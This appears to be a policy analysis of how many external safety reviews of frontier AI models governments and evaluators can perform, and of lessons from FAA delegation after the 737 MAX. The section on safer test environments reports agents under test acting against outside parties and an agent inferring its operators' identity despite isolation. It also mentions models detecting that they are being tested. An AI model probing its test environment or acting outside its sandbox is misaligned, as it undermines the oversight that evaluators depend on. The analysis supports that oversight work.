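A cap on tokens per minute can use up most of a short testing window. If four teams equally share a connection that allows two million tokens a minute, each gets 500,000. At that rate, one team's 40 attempts at a long hacking task, at 100 million tokens each, would take more than five and a half days. A team with the connection to itself would need about 33 hours. Reviewers can save some of this time by using tokens more carefully. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and continues where uncertainty is high.

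Short tests can still find serious problems. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes an AISI tester who found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours of getting access, and extended it over two more days. But a clean result after three days should reassure people far less than a clean result after a month. If testers have a 20% chance each day of discovering a particular flaw, they have a 49% chance of finding it in three days, the time Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, and about a 99% chance in the 20 business days that the EU code gives as an example.

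### Who can insist on access

AISI's access has become less secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving AISI access first, although it gave access to comparable American organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was reportedly the first major model that a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, and Anthropic did not publicly explain why. The British government responded that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision left the largest known team of government reviewers without pre-release access to a leading model, though one case does not establish a policy.

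American rules may make this more common. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unresolved in October whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The June export controls went further, covering foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On its face, such a rule would bar a French engineer at an evaluator in California as well as AISI's staff in London.

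The government later allowed access for some partners it did not name, and lifted the controls on June 30, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). If the government imposed the controls again, an evaluator with many foreign staff could suddenly lose much of its team.

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than AISI. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which could give outside reviewers the standing they lack. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

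This power is better suited to investigating a model already on the EU market than to reviewing one before release, and using it still requires people to do the testing. The EU's cyber security agency relied on months of negotiation instead, and began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have.

### Why companies restrict access, and what could reassure them

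Developers have several reasons to be careful about giving reviewers access to their models. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards indefinitely. Reviewers may learn trade secrets and later work for a rival. A version without safeguards is dangerous if a tester's account is hacked, and each new group of testers takes time from engineers preparing the release. Giving access to a government also carries security risks, since the Congressional Research Service points out that holding sensitive details about many models would make federal systems a target. A company may also want to avoid bad findings, and outsiders can't easily tell this motive from the others.

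Developers can address concerns about theft by having reviewers work in secure rooms. Reviewers use the developer's computers in its building, as METR's team has done at Anthropic, and take away only notes that the company has checked. This lets them study very sensitive material, but a reviewer can be in only one company's room at a time. The company also has to check the notes without using this as an excuse to remove criticism.

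Remote-access software is easier to share. Reviewers write an analysis, the software runs it on the developer's computers, and the reviewers receive only the kinds of results that both sides have agreed on. A white-box test could run this way without anyone copying the weights. The method works well when reviewers know exactly what they want to measure, but it is slower for exploratory work, where they choose each question based on the last result and the developer may have to approve every new type of output.

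Both methods also require reviewers to trust the developer with their tests. A developer that sees private test questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. Classified tests are harder to run because they normally have to stay on government-approved computers. Either the developer has to let its model run on those computers, or the government has to set up an approved system at the developer's site.

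### The cost of safer test environments

In 2026, AI agents under test acted against outside parties several times, including in a test that AISI ran and disclosed in its *Incident Report*. Such incidents give developers another reason to limit access and mean that evaluators need good security as well as good tests.

AISI had already found that ordinary isolation lets an agent learn more than one might expect. In an experiment published in April, an agent inside a closed test environment named the institute, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. In July, AISI described using frontier models to search its research platform for security mistakes. On October 1, about two months after disclosing the incident, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

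Building and monitoring safer environments takes staff time away from testing. If two engineers spend three months building an environment that serves eight reviews, each review's share is 120 hours. If people also watch 40 attempts live, with one person for every ten attempts and each attempt lasting 28 hours, that adds 112 hours. Together they would increase the labour in a standard review by about 8%. These figures rest on assumptions, and a small evaluator that does only two reviews a year would spend far more staff time per review.

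The simplest precaution is to disconnect the test from the internet, which takes almost no labour but makes the test less realistic. The model can't look things up or download tools as a real attacker would, so it may seem less capable than it is, and it may detect from the missing connection that it is being tested. Engineers can build a realistic imitation of the internet instead, but that takes longer, and they have to keep improving it as models get better at detecting imitations.

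## Reviews needed compared with reviews possible

Today's reviewers could give every new model from the five leading American developers a standard review by two separate bodies, but with almost no time to spare. If each developer released a new generation every month, more than a quarter of the models could not be reviewed this way. If each released one every week, more than four-fifths could not. Some of the estimates behind these results could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

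### How many frontier models appear in a year

The main count covers December 5, 2025 to December 4, 2026, and includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A model counts if it is general-purpose, has a new version number, and was available to at least some customers. Models count as one if they are from the same family and launched on the same day, or if they differ only in their safeguards, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls two configurations of one model. The count leaves out the smallest and cheapest tier, such as Claude Haiku, and models with a narrow purpose, such as generating images.

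| Developer | Releases | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5; Mythos Preview; Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| OpenAI | 9 | GPT-5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 Astra, 6 Sol, 6.1 and 6.2 |
| Google | 9 | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash, 4 Argon, 4 Carbon and 4 Neon |
| xAI | 5 | Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 |
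| Meta | 4 | Muse Spark, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 |
| Total | 39 | |

The total may be slightly low, because records of releases since early October are less complete.

Other rules give very different totals. The research group Epoch AI publishes the capabilities index mentioned earlier, which has data up to September 1. Only five releases set a new record on it in the nine months before then, or about seven a year. Four were from OpenAI and one was from Anthropic. The index does not include Mythos Preview.

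Brundage and colleagues use a wider rule, which includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. In the same nine months, developers around the world made 49 launches that scored at least as high as the best model of a year earlier, or about 65 a year. Chinese companies made 22 of the 49.

None of these counts include model generations that never reach customers. DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), the log of a commercial model tracker, mentions unconfirmed reports that OpenAI scrapped a planned GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised concerns. If the reports are true, reviewers who examine only released models would have missed this one.

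### Which laws require an outside review

No law requires an outside review of all 39 models. The EU AI Act makes developers evaluate models with systemic risk, but they can do this themselves. The requirement to use external evaluators comes from the voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which made 30 of the 39 releases, have signed it. Meta is the most prominent developer that has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

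The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if a company's documents are insufficient or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It therefore reviews models case by case, and the law does not require a set number of reviews.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as signed in 2025, do not require outside review. Both mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 also requires them to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

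### How much faster new generations could come

The five developers averaged 7.8 releases each over the year, or one every 47 days. Monthly releases would be only about one and a half times as frequent, and weekly releases almost seven times.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Extending this trend gives a score of about 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. Linear growth implies no further acceleration, so it is consistent with about 39 releases a year. But the pace has already changed once, because models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

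METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a faster pace. If the number of releases doubled along with the speed of improvement, the five developers would make 78 releases a year. At the top of METR's range, 2.9 times the earlier pace, they would make 113. Monthly generations are therefore well within published estimates. Neither source predicts weekly generations.

### How many reviews the pool can do

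The number of reviews that the pool can complete in a year is

people × share of time on reviews × hours per year ÷ (hours per review × number of bodies repeating it).

For example, 250 people who spend 40% of a 1,700-hour year on reviews supply 170,000 hours. If a review takes 4,000 hours and two bodies separately review each model, those hours cover about 21 models a year.

The earlier estimate of 145 full-time reviewers already accounts for people who spend only part of their time on reviews. At 1,700 hours each, they supply 246,500 hours a year. A standard review takes 2,840 hours, so if two bodies review each model, the pool can cover about 43 models a year.

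| Pace | Releases a year | Share that could get a standard review | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past twelve months | 39 | all | 130 |
| Monthly from each developer | 60 | 72% | 200 |
| Twice the past pace | 78 | 56% | 260 |
| Weekly from each developer | 260 | 17% | 870 |

If the pool grew at the central estimate of 19% a year, it would reach 200 reviewers in almost two years and 870 in just over ten.

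The result for weekly releases may be too pessimistic. If each release were a smaller advance, a set of tests would last for more models, and building it would take less work per review. Even if a set lasted about six months, as it does when it serves four models from one developer at today's pace, the pool would need about 620 reviewers. A standard review also takes at least three weeks, so a developer would release several more models before each review ended.

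Today's small surplus could easily not exist in practice, because academic groups and most smaller governments lack early access to models. Without them, the pool has 127 full-time reviewers, who could cover 38 releases, one fewer than the number released in the past year.

Some skills run short sooner than others. A standard review takes about 500 hours of testing for each risk area, so two reviews of each of 39 releases would require about 23 full-time people on biology and chemistry. SecureBio has perhaps ten, and governments add about nine if their reviewers are divided evenly among the eight skills, for a total of 19, about four fewer than needed.

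The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of review | full audit to narrow check | 13 to 474 |
| Full-time reviewers | 55 to 409 | 16 to 122 |
| Bodies reviewing each model | four to one | 22 to 87 |
| Hours for a standard review | 5,720 to 2,360 | 22 to 52 |
| Working hours a year | 1,500 to 1,800 | 38 to 46 |

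The depth of review affects the estimated shortage far more than any other input. Depth is a choice, and the shortage disappears if a 260-hour check of one risk counts as a review. Among the empirical inputs, the number of full-time reviewers has the largest effect and is one of the least certain.

### Why a nearly full schedule causes long waits

A pool of reviewers that can do 43 reviews and has 39 to do is using about 90% of its capacity. Running this close to capacity leads to long delays because models do not arrive at even intervals. Reviewers with no new model to test in January cannot save those hours for September. They can build tests in the meantime, but this helps with only part of the later work.

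In the simplest model of a queue, one team takes jobs in order of arrival, and both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of the jobs vary at random. If *u* is the share of capacity in use, the average wait before a review starts is

*u*/(1 − *u*) × the average length of a review.

When the team uses 50% of its capacity, the average wait is as long as one review. The wait rises to 4 times that length at 80%, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. To keep the average wait down to one review, the team would need twice the capacity that the work itself requires. For the past year's releases, that would mean about 260 full-time reviewers instead of 130.

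The simple model exaggerates the delay for a pool with several teams. If five teams shared one queue and 90% of their capacity was in use, the average wait would fall from nine review lengths to about one and a half, although dividing the same people into five teams also makes each review take longer. The simple model's average wait would also halve if every review took the same time.

The past year's 39 releases were unevenly spaced, with none in January and ten in September. Four of those ten came out from September 1 to 3, and the other six between the 21st and the 30th. A pool of reviewers that could finish 3.6 reviews a month would have entered September with about one unfinished review, ended the month with seven, and still had four at the end of November.

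Government intervention can add to the bunching of releases. codingwithroby (2026), a newsletter for programmers, lists five frontier models that launched or returned between July 1 and July 16. They include Fable 5, which returned after a 19-day government suspension, and GPT-5.6, whose general release followed a limited release that the government had requested. Holding a model back gives its reviewers more time, but it can also push the release into a month when they have other models to test.

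Developers seldom wait for reviewers, so this delay does little to postpone releases. Instead, reviewers skip a model, or spend a few days on it and leave out parts of the review.

### What official and expert staffing targets would buy

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI, the American testing centre since renamed CAISSI. The limited version, at $26 million a year, could run basic evaluations of the most serious risks. The equipped version is the $84 million one mentioned earlier. IFP assumes $350,000 per employee, adds 10% for overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and 8% for computing. On those assumptions, the two budgets would pay for about 57 and 185 people.

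The equipped version includes $38.3 million for building evaluations and standards, running evaluations and monitoring the field. If all of it went to staff, it would fund about 109 people, who would also study foreign models and write standards. If they spent 40% of their time on reviews, as assumed earlier for technical staff, they would do the work of about 44 full-time reviewers, compared with about 12 now.

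Hacking tests have become too easy for frontier models within months, so IFP's assumption that tests will run "for many years before needing major updates" looks wrong. IFP expects engineers to move to other work after the first wave of tests, but if other tests become outdated as quickly, CAISI will need those engineers permanently, and $84 million may be too little.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He said it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of critical technical experts CAISI could hire. According to Transformer,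 a procedural rule prevented the committee from authorising more than $20 million a year.

For the EU, Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That target is separate from the size of the whole AI Office, which Forkast puts at roughly 165 people. The office's safety unit has only about 40, according to Pisonero Hernández. If the target refers to that unit alone, its staff would have to grow by about 41% a year for four years. If it also covers the regulation and compliance unit, the combined staff, now 71, would have to grow by about 23% a year.

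*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine existing audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical devices, company accounts and the cyber security of nuclear plants. It found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves, and employ more people for it, when the possible harm is severe and uncertain, when checking a company's claims is costly, and when a few companies dominate the market. Advanced AI probably meets all these conditions, so the paper concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of public auditors. It also assumed that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen people.

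Stein and colleagues compared industries of different sizes by scaling each regime's staff to an American AI industry worth $25 billion. On that scale, aviation's 1,800 auditors are equivalent to 600 to 900, and the 40 in nuclear cyber security are equivalent to between 1,250 and 2,000.

| Target | Staff |
|---|---|
| House committee's bill, $20 million | about 44 |
| IFP, limited CAISI, $26 million | about 57 |
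| IFP, equipped CAISI, $84 million | about 185 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment, $100 million | about 220 |
| Pour Demain, EU by 2030 | at least 160 |
| Stein and colleagues, on the pattern of medical devices | 100 to 200 |
| Stein and colleagues, on the pattern of aviation | 600 to 900 |
| Stein and colleagues, on the pattern of nuclear cyber security | 1,250 to 2,000 |

The scaled figures are a weak guide, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The AI industry is much larger than it was in 2024, so the same method would now give far higher numbers, even though a model does not take more work to review when its developer's sales grow. The comparison is more useful for showing that governments already employ more than a thousand auditors in some individual fields, so a few hundred for frontier AI would not be unusual.

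If the United States funded the equipped version of CAISI and the EU reached 160 people, with 40% of their time going to reviews, the pool would have about 229 full-time reviewers, assuming nothing else changed. They could cover 69 releases a year. That is enough for monthly generations, with little slack for busy months, but only about a quarter of what weekly generations would require.

### Whether reviewing only large changes is enough

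Most releases are small steps, so reviewers could save time by reserving full reviews for the large ones. Epoch AI scored 24 of the 39 releases, and only six of those beat their developer's previous best by at least three points, which is about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. The same proportion over a full year would mean ten large steps.

This rule can miss a large gain made in several small steps. GPT-5.3 Codex improved on its predecessor by 1.2 points and GPT-5.4 Pro by another 2.3, so neither would have had a full review, although together they gained 3.5. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing each model with the last one that had a full review. Nine of the 24 would then qualify, or about 15 a year.

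The other 24 releases in a year would still need some checking. If each got a narrow check in all four risk areas, at 260 hours per area, two bodies would need about 80 full-time reviewers to cover all the year's releases, compared with 130 if every model had a standard review. If generations came monthly, with the same proportion of large changes, they would need about 120. Today's pool of reviewers could do that much work, so this is the strongest objection to the claim that reviewers cannot keep up.

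The saving is much smaller when releases are very frequent. If developers released weekly and 30 of the 260 models a year were large changes, twice as many as now, the two bodies would need about 380 reviewers, mostly for the narrow checks. Checking only one risk for each of the smaller changes would reduce this to about 170, still slightly more than the present pool.

It is also hard to tell in advance which changes are large. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a threshold of three points is within the margin of error. A single score can also hide a jump in one dangerous ability. A model's name is no better guide. Claude Haiku 5.5 belongs to the small tier that the main count leaves out, but DemandSphere records that it scored 72.4% on a computer-use test, up from 15.7% for the previous Haiku. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on its predecessor instead of a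 new base model, but the model's score on a test of computer terminal work rose from 81.6% to 90.8%.

A rule that requires a full review only after large changes needs a quick test in each risk area to decide which models qualify. If the developer runs that test, reviewers have to either trust the result or repeat the test. Repeating it takes much less work than a full review, so the rule is still worth using, but how much work it saves depends on whether the tests are quick, up to date and hard for a developer to game.

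### Whether authority matters more than headcount

More reviewers would make little difference if nobody acted on their findings. American decisions in 2026 support this objection. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the controls took it offline, and CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders mainly decided the outcome. No federal official or AI company is legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

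Doubling CAISI's staff would probably not have changed those decisions. A better-documented finding might have had more influence, but the tests CAISI had apparently already done seem to have had little. At today's pace, a lack of authority therefore probably limits American government reviews more than a lack of staff does.

The EU has the opposite problem. Christoph explains that the AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. But the unit that would have to justify such an order is small, and Christoph thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. Transformer has argued that even 160 people might be too few for the AI Office as a whole. An order to withdraw a model would probably face a legal challenge, so the office would need stronger evidence than a voluntary adviser does, and therefore more reviewer-hours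 per model.

Authority can also increase the number of reviews required. A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and would have it license private organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. If the bill became law, every frontier developer would need an auditor at about the same time, and CAISI would need some of the same experts to license and supervise the auditors.

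## Delegated review: the aviation model

A regulator with too few reviewers can authorise private individuals and organisations to make some of its findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades, and its "designees" do most of the checking that new aircraft meet FAA safety rules. The arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, and AI lacks most of the conditions that make it work in aviation.

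### How the FAA delegates

The FAA appoints private people, called individual designees, to carry out particular examinations, inspections or tests. Some work for aircraft manufacturers, and others are consultants who can take any client. Designees also examine pilots' health and give flight tests for pilots' licences.

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a company instead. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the scheme to let more organisations do a wider range of tasks. The company, called the ODA holder, forms a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* explains that a unit member making a finding for the FAA is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company still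 pays the member's salary.

To qualify for an ODA, a company needs enough facilities, staff and experience with FAA requirements. It must also give unit members enough authority and keep their other duties from interfering with their work for the FAA. A company that meets these conditions still gets an ODA only if the FAA needs the function delegated. The FAA's *AC ODA Policy External FAQs* (2026) calls delegation "a privilege, not a right".

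The FAA may delegate any function it considers appropriate to the holder's qualifications, according to the law firm Adams and Reese. Unit members approve designs, witness tests, inspect parts and issue certificates. The FAA meant to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical ones, but in practice it delegates much more. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites FAA data showing that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. The FAA still issues the type certificate, which approves a design, and remains responsible for the aircraft's compliance.

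A team of FAA staff supervises each ODA holder. It approves the holder's procedures, reviews its work, and can limit its authority if the holder's staff are too few or too inexperienced. The FAA can also withdraw a delegation or remove an individual designee, but removals are rare and slow. In one case, more than three years passed between the FAA's first concerns about a designee and the end of his appointment. In another, an examiner had given test applicants the answers, and the legal dispute over his removal lasted 18 months.

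At the end of 2025 the FAA had 8,452 designees and 72 ODA holders, according to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. A decade earlier there were about 80 holders, according to the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2015). The FAA's aviation safety organisation had 7,477 staff in January 2026, or about 1.1 designees per employee. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* lists 4,086 inspectors and 728 engineers, or about 1.8 designees per inspector or engineer.

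Both ratios probably understate how much the FAA delegates. The agency lists ODA holders separately, so its designee total seems to leave out the members of company units. Boeing's unit alone had over 1,000 members in 2024. According to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from the aviation trade association NATA, the FAA now wants to replace some individual designees with ODAs because it finds organisations more efficient to manage.

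### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not regain control.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated those too.

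Boeing's unit members did not tell the FAA several things it needed to know. Early in the MAX programme, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Several unit members knew, but no rule required them to report it and none did. In 2013 a unit member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have led to more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a unit member questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that this broke no requirement and made only minor changes, and the FAA was never told about the concern.

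The FAA also failed to share information internally. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the aircraft, without telling the FAA office that oversaw the company's unit. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the redesign but didn't tell the overseeing office, which learned of it only after the first crash.

Unit members were also under pressure from their employer. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They would have dealt regularly with an FAA contact under the older system of individual designees, but under the ODA, Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This saved the FAA time but made it easier for colleagues to explain away a concern before the FAA heard of it. A December 2021 staff report by the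 Senate Commerce Committee describes a similar conflict at the engine maker GE, where Mr Kucera had to test engines for the FAA and also prepare them to pass.

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for about 1,500 unit members, according to an international team of aviation authorities that reviewed the 737 MAX's certification. That is one employee for every 33 members, or one engineer for every 62. Other official counts are close, including one of 47 staff quoted in The Columbian, a newspaper. The international team found that each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff, some of them new engineers with little relevant experience. It also suggested that FAA engineers had not been involved enough in the MAX to judge whether it complied.

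Democratic staff wrote the House report, which is highly critical of Boeing, but a 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General supports its main points. The auditors found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members adequately independent, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Stricter compliance with that process would therefore probably not have prevented the crashes.

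### Reform, a new failure and the return of delegation

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which strengthened the FAA's oversight of unit members and allowed larger fines for companies that pressure them. Earlier penalties had been small. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases that included alleged pressure on unit members. That amount equals about half an hour of Boeing's 2018 gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion for the year.

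The FAA took until October 2025 to put some of the act's protections into its procedures. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, the FAA now approves the unit members whom aircraft designers select and assigns them advisers. The new procedures also explicitly allow unit members to talk to the FAA. Since March 2026, the FAA's notice *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training* (2026) has also required companies to train unit members in ethics.

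The act also required an independent panel, which studied Boeing from March 2023 to February 2024 and held more than 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising its unit, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. It also heard that experienced people were leaving Boeing's unit without being replaced, and that the FAA's oversight staff had a similar problem. Delegation had therefore not freed the FAA from the shortage of experts, because both Boeing and the FAA needed them.

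On January 5, 2024, while the panel was still at work, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX at 16,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, according to a letter from Senator Grassley. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) described those processes in its title as "not effective". Flying's *DOT Audit* reported that the auditors made 16 recommendations.

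Delegating the final sign-off cannot explain this failure, because in 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the MAX's airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. An FAA inspector who checks a finished aircraft can miss a fault from earlier in production, just as a company's inspector can. Taking work back from designees improves safety only if the regulator's own staff can find the problem.

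The FAA also withdrew Boeing's authority to issue certificates for the 787 in 2022. It returned part of the authority for both aircraft in September 2025. Boeing and the FAA then issued certificates on alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. Over eight months, production quality findings were similar whichever of them issued the certificates. From July 20, 2026, Boeing could issue all the certificates again, and the FAA (2026) said its inspectors would spend more of their time on earlier stages of production. The trial is good evidence that Boeing's unit had not become more lenient than the FAA, although both could have missed the same faults.

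The FAA was more cautious about new design work. When it approved the MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other new or safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026). The whole review took almost a decade. A frontier model is more like a new flight-control system than the next aircraft off a production line, so the FAA's practice suggests that a government should do much of the review itself.

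### Whether AI meets the conditions

**Agreed technical standards.** An aviation designee mostly checks a design against written rules, but AI reviewers have few such rules. Even under the EU code, each company decides what level of risk it will accept. Two competent reviewers can run the same test and disagree about whether the model is safe enough. AI review meets this condition only for narrow tasks, such as running a fixed set of hacking challenges with an agreed number of attempts and tokens.

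**Stable designs.** The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. A designee could rely on decades of experience with most of the aircraft, but the fatal problem came from a new function in the old design. The inspector general recommended in 2021 that the FAA update its rule on changed products to deal with such cases, and the federal oversight website still lists this recommendation as open. The EU code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" carries the same risk, because a model can resemble its predecessor on most tests and differ in one dangerous way. The condition of stable designs does not hold for AI models, which change much faster than aircraft. A leading American developer releases a model every 47 days on average, and retraining can change abilities that nobody meant to change.

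Individual designees can lose their appointment. The House committee quotes a former Boeing engineer who told The Seattle Times that, under the old system, designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought this check had disappeared under the ODA. AI evaluators have reputations to protect, and many care a lot about safety, but no regulator can revoke their right to practise. They also have no common professional duty to report a danger when their contract does not require it. Accreditation could create both a revocable right to practise and a duty to report, but it does not yet exist for AI evaluators.

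**Delegated review needs a regulator able to check samples.** Oversight of frontier AI meets this condition only in part, and no single government meets it in full. Governments have about 74 full-time reviewers of frontier models, compared with the FAA's 4,814 inspectors and engineers. The FAA also mostly hires experienced people, whose average age on joining its aviation safety organisation is 46. AISI has the skill to check other people's work but no legal power to demand it. The EU AI Office has the power but few testers, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre is short of both power and staff.

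Sampling can also miss most of the flawed reviews. Suppose outside auditors complete 78 reviews in a year, four of which are seriously flawed, and the regulator thoroughly checks 16 chosen at random. It has a 61% chance of picking at least one flawed review, but on average it would find fewer than one of the four. Random checks are useful mainly as a deterrent, which works only if a bad reviewer has something to lose. A regulator would do better to concentrate its checks on reviews of models that seem to have gained dangerous abilities.

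**Legal protection for designees.** An American aircraft manufacturer that interferes with its unit members can face a fine, and the FAA has a team that helps investigate alleged interference. AI evaluators rely mostly on their contracts for protection. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can hire another evaluator for the next model, and the first would find it hard to prove that its findings were the reason. AI evaluation does not meet this condition either, though the EU code's contractual safeguards offer some protection.

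ODA provides so many reviewers because it uses the manufacturers' own staff. AI companies also have many people who could do this work, but they would not be external reviewers. External reviewers would be more like the independent consultants who act for the FAA, and very few people in AI could fill that role.

### Other ways to license outsiders

American lawmakers have considered licensing private auditors instead of company units. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would have the Commerce Department's testing centre license them as independent verification organisations.

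The auditors would have much less influence than an FAA designee. An airline cannot fly an aircraft without a certificate, so a designee can block an aircraft by refusing approval. A developer could release a model against its auditor's recommendations. Transformer reported in July 2026 that nobody had introduced the bill, and that a provision overriding state AI laws left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. The plan for auditors could return as a separate bill.

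Accounting has a model with a stronger overseer. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can punish them. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. It examines a selection of each firm's audits instead of repeating them all.

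An AI version of the PCAOB could find weak auditors without reviewing every model itself. But companies under the PCAOB choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor can lose a client by being too strict. The PCAOB also inspects audits after they are finished. A company can correct its published figures at that point, but an AI developer cannot recall a model once it has released the weights publicly.

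The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, funded by fees from companies that opt in. A developer could then no longer pick the most agreeable auditor, and auditors would have less reason to please the companies they review.

A clearinghouse could also spread the workload more evenly. Ten leading models appeared in September 2026, and a body that knew every auditor's schedule could have directed work to teams with free time. But a clearinghouse could do little about risks that only one or two teams can test. If SecureBio is the only available group with the right biology skills, even a neutral clearinghouse will have to assign it the work.

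Because the fees are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad review can stay out. Political influence is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the technical work because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so an administration could press it to accredit or assign auditors the administration preferred. Congress would need to protect the assignment process, for instance by requiring random selection among qualified auditors with enough free staff.

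### How many reviews one overseer could handle

The time that a government needs for each delegated review depends on how much of the work it keeps and how much of the rest it checks. If a review takes *h* hours, the government keeps a share *k*, checks a share *c* of the remainder, and spends *a* hours on licensing and administration, its own staff need

*h* × (*k* + *c* × (1 − *k*)) + *a* hours.

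The estimates use the standard review of 2,840 hours and a working year of 1,700 hours. They assume that two bodies review each of the past year's 39 models, which makes 78 reviews, except under the company-unit scheme, where each model gets one review. The other assumptions are:

- **Company units:** the government keeps 20% of the work, checks 10% of the rest, and spends 200 hours a year supervising each of five units.
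- **Verification organisations:** the government checks 10% of the work and spends 200 hours a year on each of ten licensed auditors.
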